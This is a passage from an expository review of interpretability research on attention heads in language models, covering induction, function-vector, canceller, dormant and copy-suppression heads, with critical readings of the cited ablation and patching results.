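Translation is harder to fit under this label. In text that repeats sentences in English, French and German, Olsson and colleagues' head with the low copying score attended to the translation of the word that should come next. But copying a French word would give the wrong answer in an English sentence, and the head didn't always raise the right word's logit directly. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further. Another of their heads attended to earlier lines built on the same template, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65%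 of its attention on the right positions. Both heads also passed the random-token test. The heads may perform one general operation that includes literal copying as a special case, or they may copy literally from some inputs and match abstractly when earlier layers supply abstract ones.

### Copying tokens and copying words

In translation, a head could copy the meaning of a word and leave the choice of language to other components. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found evidence for this in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The idea of two routes comes from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries can understand a word but not sound it out, and may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

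To find concept heads, the researchers used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a prompt in which the word was about to repeat and patched it into a prompt that did not contain the word. If the head carried the whole word, the patch should raise the probability of the second token, "ax", one position later. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the patch's effect on the probability of the next token. The two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. When "windowpane" was about to repeat, token heads attended to "window" and concept heads attended to the final piece, "ane".

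Even the top concept head in Llama-2-7B, head 14.1, raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on this test, about ten times as much as the runner-up. Ablating groups of heads while the model copies or translates lists of ten words gives stronger evidence. Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense tokens after its leading token heads were ablated, but it could still translate. Ablating its leading concept heads instead made it do badly on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it copied nonsense as well as before. It could copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads is enough. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but ablating the token heads gave a less clear result in Pythia-6.9B.

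When the researchers ablated 32 token heads and asked Llama-2-7B to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a Python loop, wrote different code that does the same thing.

Patching also suggests that concept heads carry a word's meaning separately from its language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

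These results justify splitting the label "induction head", but the two groups overlap. In each model, some heads rank in the top 64 on both scores. In Llama-2-7B, head 11.2 has the third-highest token score and also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

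### Function vectors and learning from examples

Induction heads are known largely for the claim that they explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to improve its predictions. The best-known form is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova tested the claim by ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. In one task, Llama-3-8B saw ten labelled letter sequences and had to label another. The label was "Foo" if the sequence repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it did not. Ablating the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, while ablating random heads from the same layers reduced it to 85.9%. Blocking only the top heads' attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one reduced accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the drop came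 from losing the induction pattern.

There is a rival explanation. Suppose a prompt gives the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small", then asks about "clean". A function vector for this task, built from the outputs of certain attention heads, makes the model give the opposite even without useful examples. To find the heads that supply it, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the task. They then shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task, and patch in the average:

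FV score = P(right answer, after patching the head) − P(right answer, without patching)

Both probabilities are for the prompts with shuffled answers. Function vector (FV) heads are the heads with the highest average scores over many tasks, and the sum of their average outputs for one task is that task's function vector. Some of these heads make the right answer less likely on certain tasks, and the average score can hide this change of sign.

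*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, the typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on FV score.

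Because of this correlation, removing induction heads can also remove FV heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than after removing random heads, in line with the earlier result. They then repeated the test but kept any induction head that was also in the top 2% for FV score. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy then fell about as much as it did with random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially, even when they kept the top induction heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

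The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because the researchers selected them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The results also don't fully explain away Crosbie and Shutova's. Llama-3-8B was not among the 12 models, and arbitrary labels such as "Foo" may make copying from the prompt more useful than it is for antonyms. FV heads may also need the blocked attention pattern, since they too have to get information about the task from the examples.

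The choice of measure accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on that measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. Which heads drive in-context learning therefore depends on which ability the term refers to. Feucht and colleagues add that the standard induction score identifies heads that copy text verbatim, which few-shot tasks may seldom require.

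Concept heads and FV heads are also related. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest FV score by a large margin. Patching concept heads as a group changes which word the model translates, while patching FV heads as a group changes the language of the answer. But these group results can't show which of these roles the shared top head performs, or whether it performs both.

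### A label that expires during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many eventual FV heads first had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. They found no head that changed from an FV head into an induction head.

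Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction is a stepping stone, which some heads abandon once they have learned something more useful. However, some FV heads never had a high induction score, so this can't be the only way such heads form. Alternatively, the heads that changed may be polysemantic. They might still perform induction but also attend to other things, which would lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt object that FV heads with low induction scores matter a great deal for few-shot accuracy, so the two operations don't need to occur together. This shows that FV heads can work without induction, but not that the heads that changed have lost it. Testing those heads on natural text with repeated passages would help to settle the question.

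In either case, a label from an early checkpoint may be wrong for the finished model. A description of the algorithm may stay accurate longer than a list of the heads that implement it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training and found that the heads performing a function could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

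### Different tests pick different heads

Which heads count as FV heads also depends on the test used to find them. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compares two ways of finding the heads that represent a task. It uses seven relations, including antonyms and past tenses, each presented as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. The first method is the patching test for FV heads. The second compares a head's outputs over 1,050 prompts and gives a high score if prompts about the same relation produce similar outputs, regardless of format. The paper calls the sum of the outputs of the best heads on this second test a concept vector. Despite the similar name, this test is different from the one that finds concept induction heads.

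In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 heads from the two methods had one head in common. The top 100 had 28 in common, about three times the 10 expected by chance (100 × 100 / 1,024). The two properties are therefore related, even though the highest-ranked heads are almost entirely different.

The vectors also behave differently. In one experiment, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, then gave the word "salty". Llama-3.1-70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers added antonym vectors that they had extracted from each format:

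| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation. In most other cases, concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. Calling the FV heads "antonym heads" would leave out that they also help determine the language and layout of the answer.

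Concept vectors have a different weakness. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples of the task, and even patching between formats did not pick out their heads. These heads may recognise a task that other heads carry out, or they may be a backup that the model seldom needs. Either list could reasonably be described as the heads that represent a task, yet in Llama-3.1-70B the two lists share none of their top 20 heads.

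## Roles that change with the task

A head can rank as important in every task tested and still contribute something different in each. It may make the right answer more likely in one task and less likely in another, or respond to a different part of the same prompt. Some heads contribute almost nothing until a particular kind of text appears. The weights are the same in every task, so it isn't obvious whether such a head has changed its role or is applying the same operation to different input.

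### Writers and cancellers

Han-yu Wang looked for heads that work against the right answer in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. The tasks are artificial. A prompt shows four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B, and the model has to label a fifth pair:

3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

The hidden rule here is that A means the sum is above 7, so the answer is A. The "hierarchical" task has four rules of this kind, such as whether the two numbers are equal. In the "modular" task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Han-yu Wang ran both tasks on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and measured the right label's lead:

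R = log p(right label) − log p(other label)

The unit is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. A lead of 0.29 nats means the correct label is about 1.3 times as probable as the other.

The search began with 20 to 30 heads per model and task, chosen because they contributed a lot directly to the lead or because their contribution depended on the labels in the examples. Han-yu Wang then made pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules behind the examples. In the run with the changed rule, one head at a time got back its original direct contribution to the output. The score is the share of the difference between the two runs that this restored:

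d = average of (R_head − R_changed) / (R_original − R_changed)

A head with a statistically significant effect is a writer if d is at least 0.05 and a canceller if d is −0.05 or lower. There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations of model and task, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks. One canceller, L11H4 in the smallest model, had a d of −0.22 on the hierarchical task and −0.19 on the modular one.

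The next step was to zero-ablate each group on 500 new prompts:

| Task and model | Change in lead without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, intact → without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
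| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

The signs came out as expected every time, and removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. The intact models are barely more accurate than random guessing. If the prompts sample rules and number pairs evenly, about 61% of the hierarchical questions and 71% of the modular ones involve a pair that fails the rule. A model that always gave the label for "fails" would then do at least as well as every intact model in the table, and any ablation that tilted the model towards that label would raise accuracy. There is some sign of this in the modular task, where replacing the writers with their average output raised accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 points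 but lowered the right label's average lead. The score d is less affected, because a constant push towards one label is the same in both runs and cancels out in the difference.

### How strong effects can add up to nothing

On the hierarchical task, the smallest model has eight writers, which add 0.25 nats to the right answer's average lead, and six cancellers, which reduce it by 0.29. Ablating all 14 heads together changes the lead by 0.00 nats, so a researcher who had found them as a single group and tested them only together would naturally conclude that the group doesn't matter. In all six combinations, the joint effect under zero ablation was within 0.09 nats of the sum of the two separate effects. The joint figure therefore measures the balance between the groups, not the size of either group's effect.

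The exact zero is partly an artifact of the method. Mean ablation of the same heads gives −0.34 for the writers, +0.29 for the cancellers and −0.17 for both together.

Averaging over prompts can hide effects in the same way. Zeroing all 14 heads left the average lead unchanged but raised accuracy from 54.6% to 57.6%, so the lead on individual prompts must have changed. On the modular task, removing both groups from the same model lowered the average lead by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen when small gains turn wrong answers into right ones while the lead shrinks a lot on questions the model still gets right.

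Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect avoids the cancellation but discards the sign. Han-yu Wang took the 20 heads with the largest absolute effect in each combination and checked which known writers and cancellers were among them. On the hierarchical task, these lists included 9 of 14 cancellers and only 1 of 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers. The listed heads with a known sign therefore mostly oppose the answer on the hierarchical task and mostly support it on the modular task, a difference that calling them all "rule heads" would hide.

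### From rules to words

The groups kept their signs when Han-yu Wang moved them from one rule task to the other, which has the same format and the same labels, A and B. The results were less uniform on two vocabulary tasks, where the model had to give a word's opposite or name a country's capital. These tests used only the smallest model and measured the change in the right answer's logit.

On capitals, ablating either group of cancellers raised the right answer's logit, by 0.14 for one group and 0.23 for the other, so these heads were still opposing it. On antonyms, ablating the six hierarchical cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, a much larger effect than the group had on the rules and opposite in sign. L11H4 on its own weakly supports antonyms (ablating it lowers the logit by 0.069) and has almost no effect on capitals.

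The six hierarchical heads changed sign as a group, but we can't conclude that each head did. They include the three modular cancellers, L11H4, L12H0 and L14H3. Ablating just those three changed the antonym logit by +0.03, which is compatible with no effect. Most of the support must therefore come from the other three, L10H8, L13H1 and L19H15, either alone or in combination with the rest.

Ablating six heads may also damage a model in ways unrelated to the task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), ablating heads selected on a copying task had an average effect of 0.412 nats on new prompts, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Even so, the paper could not rule out generic disruption as the cause of part of the effect. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would still make the antonym result much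 more convincing.

The direction of a head's effect can change even within one task. When a prompt contradicts something a model learned in training, some heads ("context heads") push the model towards the prompt's answer and others ("memory heads") push it towards the learned one. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared prompts that only substitute a false answer with prompts in which the surrounding text also supports it. Half of the top context heads on the first kind of prompt had the opposite effect on the second. We would expect the same proportion if a head's effects on the two kinds of prompt were unrelated, so the result is weak evidence that heads systematically reverse. It is better evidence that the label "context head" is nearly useless for predicting the direction of a head's effect on a new kind of prompt. As *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes, changing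 a single head may therefore be an unreliable way to steer a model towards either the prompt's answer or the learned one.

### The same facts under two instructions

The vocabulary tests changed the task, the material and the answer format at once. Mohapatra and Bassett held the material fixed. Their prompts describe a small graph whose nodes have made-up names such as "Pibepaka", and state whether each of the edges A → B, B → C and A → C is present. Depending on the instruction, the model must say whether the path from A through B to C exists or whether there is a direct edge from A to C. The comparison uses graphs for which these two questions have opposite answers.

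In each of five models, Mohapatra and Bassett followed three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. Written as formulas, their measures of influence and importance are:

influence of i on j = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 2δ

importance of i = m − m_replaced

Here z_j is the later component's activation along the direction that separates the two instructions, measured in standard deviations. The plus and minus signs mark runs in which the earlier head's output was shifted by δ = 2 standard deviations in one direction or the other. m and m_replaced are the right answer's lead in logits before and after mean ablation of the component.

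H1's influence in the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changed as follows:

| Influence of H1 on | Path question | Direct-edge question |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.00101 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

The change of sign in the first row means that a weak negative influence has more or less disappeared. Shifting H1 by one standard deviation moves H2 by about 1.5% of a standard deviation under one instruction and 0.1% under the other. The second row is more informative. H1's influence on H3 more than doubles with the same change of instruction, so H1 hasn't simply become less active.

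The finding that influence shifts more than importance doesn't hold for the heads alone. When Mohapatra and Bassett left out the residual-stream point, influence shifted less than importance in two of the four models they compared and more in the other two. All four confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

### Switching the task from inside

Different instructions put different words in the prompt, and a head might respond to the wording. To rule this out, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the prompt the same and changed the task inside the model. They numbered the facts and asked, for example, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" They then averaged the difference between early activations for questions about Fact 2 and those for questions about Fact 1, and added it to the residual stream before layer 12. In each reference prompt used for this average, both questions had the same answer,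 so the edit doesn't simply encode an answer.

After the edit, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B each gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and still gave the right answer on the 512 where the two answers matched. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

To see what this did to H2 and H3, Mohapatra and Bassett switched one fact at a time between present and absent and measured the mean squared change in each head's output. The written question asks about fact 1 throughout:

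| Head | Response to fact 1, before → after the edit | Response to fact 2, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

After the edit, each head responds to fact 2 almost exactly as strongly as it had responded to fact 1. The description "responds to fact 1" therefore fits these heads only before the edit, while "responds to whichever fact the model is answering about" fits them both before and after.

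The swap doesn't show that H2 and H3 choose the fact, because once an earlier component has picked out a fact, almost everything after it will vary with that fact. The median late-layer head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive scores mean a shift towards the other fact. Each head also has little effect on the answer by itself. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored H2 or H3 to its pre-edit output, they undid between 0.6% and 1.6% of the shift in the answer's lead.

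They also tested whether knowing the current task helps to predict how one head affects the next. For each prompt, they nudged H2 along two directions, recorded the changes in H3, and combined these into a linear map:

M = ½ Σ b_k a_kᵀ / ‖a_k‖²

a_k is the change in H2 for direction k, and b_k is the resulting change in H3. Each prompt has one map from the unedited run and one from the edited run. The researchers then changed a fact at H2 and predicted H3's response, using either the map for the current condition or the average of the two maps. The matching map had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the averaged one in Gemma, but only 5.0% lower in Qwen.

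The small gain in Qwen may reflect the method more than the model. Compared with predicting no response, the matching map removes about 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. A linear map evidently captures little of what passes between these two heads in Qwen, so matching it to the task can't help much. The maps also have to come from the same prompt they are tested on, so they can't yet be used to predict what a head will do on a new prompt.

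H1 to H3 run under every instruction, so a study that looked only for overlap could report them as reused without detecting the differences described here. The experiments show that the same head can pass on different information under different instructions, and that its output can affect the same later component differently. Someone who changes a head to alter one behaviour therefore can't predict the side effects just from knowing that another task uses it.

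### Heads that idle on some text

In GPT-2 Medium, negative mover head 19.1 matters for indirect object identification but is inactive on the Colored Objects task. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe this pattern in general, calling a head active on a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there and dormant if its contribution is minimal.

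A dormant head usually puts its unneeded attention on the first token, which works as a sink because its value vector is close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write the head's output in a form that makes this clear:

output = (1 − A_sink) · (weighted average of the values at all other tokens)

A_sink is the attention on the sink, so the first factor scales the head's output. The sink matters to the model's performance. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that in Mistral-7B, at the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than removing the head.

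Guo and colleagues first produced the behaviour in a one-layer model with a single head. They trained it on sequences in which the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after a trigger ("t", "e" or a space) the model has to repeat the character before the trigger. The head learned to attend to the previous character at the triggers and to the start marker everywhere else. The researchers then found a head in Llama 2-7B, L16H25, that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. They say many heads depend on context in this way, and that they chose L16H25 because its condition is unusually easy to state.

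Later work found that attention alone misses many dormant heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. They zeroed a different set of heads for each input and checked how many they could remove while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1% of the original. On average, they could remove about 12% of heads, but attention to the first token identified fewer than 5%. The size of a head's output was the best guide in most models.

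It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and label an active head idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision models. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size, so heads that attend to them write almost nothing. Others have values of normal size, so a head that attends to them adds roughly the same vector at many positions. Both kinds produce the same stripe in an attention map. If language models also have the second kind, some heads that look idle are adding such a vector.

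A dormant head may not be useful on any other task. Fu and colleagues averaged the factor 1 − A_sink over all tokens in several models and found that some heads scored consistently high while many others barely contributed. They conclude that a fixed subset of heads makes most of the contribution. Their average can't distinguish a head that is always weak from one that is strong only on the 2% of text where it is useful, but it suggests that much dormancy has little to do with the task.

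In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined retrieval-head activity token by token. They hid a sentence in a long document and asked models to repeat it. A head counted as retrieving at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of 1,024 heads did this at least once, but only about 13 did so at a time. The overlap with a fixed list of the top 20 retrieval heads averaged 0.35 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set). Lin and colleagues conclude that fixed lists miss much of this activity.

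Their results support fixed lists more than this suggests. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, an overlap of 0.35 means that eight or nine of the 13 are on it. When the researchers extended the list to 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.12. The maximum possible overlap between 13 heads and 100 is 0.13, so nearly all the active heads must be on the longer list, although the researchers cite the drop as evidence that the active heads don't come from a larger fixed pool. The results are better described as a pool of about 100 retrieval heads, with different heads active at different steps. Masking the heads active at each step did more damage than masking the same number from the fixed list, but this is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected the active heads for attending to the token the model was about to produce.

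### One operation with changing input

A head's weights are the same in every task, so in all these cases the head can be said to perform the same operation on different inputs. Taken literally, this is true of every head in every model, so it doesn't help explain any particular one. The claim becomes informative when someone describes the operation briefly, without mentioning a task, and the description predicts what the head will do on new inputs.

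Copying and suppressing heads meet this standard fairly well, because their effect changes sign depending on which options they attend to. The swap between facts in Gemma and Qwen also meets it, since the heads' responses were about as strong as before but followed a different fact.

A head that sometimes idles can also be described by a single operation, if that operation can include a condition. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The paper compares it to an if-else statement. Ran-Milo's *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to treat both behaviors as one operation. It considers a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere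 else. The paper proves that a single layer of ordinary attention can do this accurately only if it puts nearly all its attention on the start token, forming a "sink", at every position other than the trigger. For deeper models, the proof shows only that a sink must occur in at least one layer at some position. A form of attention whose weights needn't add up to one can solve the task without a sink. For a head like the one in Gemma, idling is part of how it carries out its condition, so we don't need a second role to explain it.

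L11H4 is a harder case. Almost all of its direct push against the right label comes from the positions of the labels in the examples. When Han-yu Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among the positions, 82% of that push disappeared on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular one. The opposition therefore depends on what the head reads, as the reply would predict. But nobody has said what the head does with the labels, so the reply can't explain why the same head slightly helps with antonyms. The context heads that change sign present the same problem. For L16H25, we have a condition, "code", but no operation, and "code" describes a kind of document, not something the head could detect directly.

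Another result from Mohapatra and Bassett shows what the reply leaves out even when it is right. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph questions and asked whether two edges were both present. One edge was always absent at first, and they added the same vector to H2's output each time to simulate that edge appearing. When the other edge was present, so that the change could affect the answer, H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it was absent. In Gemma, the effect held up against controls for only one of the two edges. H3 may well perform the same operation in both cases, since differences in the rest of its input could explain the different responses. But the same change to H2's output had different effects, so even a perfect description of H2's operation would not tell us its role.

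The reply may also fail if a head's operation has no short description. The census of Mistral-7B found that most heads mix several kinds of reading. If much of that variety is real and not a product of the census's categories, describing a head's "one operation" will often take a long list of conditions. L11H4 would be a good head to test this on. Researchers could write down its operation from the two rule tasks, use that description to predict the head's effect on a vocabulary task that nobody has tried yet, and only then ablate the head.

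## An attention head explained over its whole input distribution

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which many papers write as L10H7, has a short description of the kind L11H4 still lacks. Studies of narrow tasks had given it two names. Wang and colleagues called it a "negative name mover" because it lowers the score of the right name in IOI sentences. It is also an "anti-induction head" because, on repeated text, it lowers the score of the token that an induction head would predict. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads of this type in larger models. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed one operation that covers both cases and measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text this operation explains.

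### Copy suppression in three steps

The operation, which they call copy suppression, lowers the score of a token that the model is about to repeat. Their main example is "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict that "love" comes next, since it has already appeared in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", because its query matches the token that the model currently predicts.
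3. The head's OV circuit writes against "love". This lowers the logit of "love", so the right word, "war", becomes more probable.

Both older labels follow from these steps. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "John", so the head attends to "John" and lowers its score. On repeated random tokens, it does the same to the token the induction heads predict. Lowering a repeated token's score hurts the prediction when that token is correct and helps when it is wrong. On web text, the head helps on average. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", it lowers the score of another "Adobe", and the text continues with "passwords".

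### Evidence from text and from weights

McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect. That 5% accounts for half of the head's benefit to the model. A completion counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions. The model's ten strongest predictions just before the head had to include a token from the context. That token had to be one of the two that the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sample met all three. The first condition is easy to meet because common words recur, but a token would rarely meet the third by chance, since the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

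A sample of text can't show what the head would do with tokens missing from it, so the researchers also studied the weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they took the output of the first MLP, which represents the token better than its raw embedding does in GPT-2 Small. They passed this vector through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

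To test the QK circuit, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a model that predicts that token. The keys were the first-MLP outputs for all tokens. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest attention score went to the token's own key. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might only be matching a token with itself, as a duplicate token head does. They therefore repeated the test with queries that represented the token as an input instead of a prediction. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds mainly to what the model predicts.

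### How much of the effect copy suppression explains

The weights show that the head can suppress almost any token, but not how much of its effect on real text comes from this suppression. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything but suppression from the head's output. From each source token, they kept only the part along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowered the token's logit. They also kept output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.

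They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if the two are identical:

D(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P · log(P / Q)

effect explained = 1 − (average D with only copy suppression kept) / (average D with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

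Suppose these are the probabilities after "All's fair in love and" (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Intact model | Head ablated | Only copy suppression kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "love" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With the head ablated, the divergence from the intact model is 0.243 − 0.139 + 0.122 = 0.226. With only copy suppression kept, it is 0.109 − 0.069 + 0 = 0.040. Copy suppression therefore explains 1 − 0.040 / 0.226, or about 82%, of the head's effect.

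For the real head on OpenWebText, the figure was 76.9%. It was 88.1% in the 1% of completions where the head matters most, as measured by how much mean ablation changes them.

It is easy to read too much into the percentage, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. In the invented example, copy suppression undoes only two-thirds of the rise in "love" but scores 82%. By the same reasoning, an unexplained 23.1% corresponds to leftover errors about half as large as those from ablating the head entirely (√0.231 ≈ 0.48).

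Other measures that McDougall and colleagues report vary widely:

| What the researchers kept, and how they scored it | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Copy suppression only, by KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only the limit on what the head writes, by KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only the limit on source tokens, by KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Copy suppression only, by average change in loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression only, by average absolute change in loss | 45% |

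Gains and losses cancel in the average change in loss, which matters here because the head hurts almost as many completions as it helps. Using the absolute change prevents this cancellation and gives a much lower figure.

Zero is also the wrong baseline for the score, because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% under the same restrictions, although 10.7 scored highest. A score of 50% would therefore be poor evidence that a head performs copy suppression. Head 10.7's score also covers only its direct effect on the logits. That direct effect accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss, but some of its influence goes through later components, especially the other negative head, 11.10.

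### The unexplained part

Some of the remaining 23.1% is probably a broader form of the same operation. When the head attends to "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" even more. In 42% of the cases where the researchers checked the OV circuit on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as a plural, a capitalised form or a word with the same root. The test discards this part of the output because it keeps only the exact token's direction. Limiting what the head writes also removes far more of its effect than limiting the source tokens (18.9 points against 4.8), as one would expect if related words made up much of the remainder. But the head could also be writing something unrelated that nobody has identified.

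A bigger gap is that the account doesn't predict when suppression switches on or how strong it will be. The 76.9% test uses the head's real attention weights and only filters which source tokens count, so it takes the strength of attention as given. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention from the predictions in the residual stream and left the OV circuit unchanged. This explained only 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two adjustment numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

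A part of the query that doesn't point along the predicted token's direction also seems to matter. In IOI sentences, this part comes mostly from the name movers, which also write the prediction, but the researchers don't know what it represents. In 39 of the 57 worst failures of the improved test, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than such words occur in normal text. The researchers take this as a sign that the test misses some cases of copy suppression, not that the head has a second role. The description is therefore good at predicting which token the head will suppress, but much weaker at predicting how much.

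### Self-repair and backup heads

Copy suppression also helps explain why ablating the name movers barely reduces the IOI circuit's performance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar result for whole attention layers, where ablating one layer increased another's effect. Self-repair is the general term for later components changing in a way that offsets an ablation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) use a simple calculation to show how this can happen without any component taking over. Suppose a copying head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the copying head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A researcher who relied on the ablation would underestimate the copying head's contribution by 70%, and might mistake the later component for a backup.

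McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total change. As a check, they replaced only the input these two heads receive from the name movers, and both heads then attended about equally to the two names. Their usual preference for the correct name therefore depends on the name movers' output.

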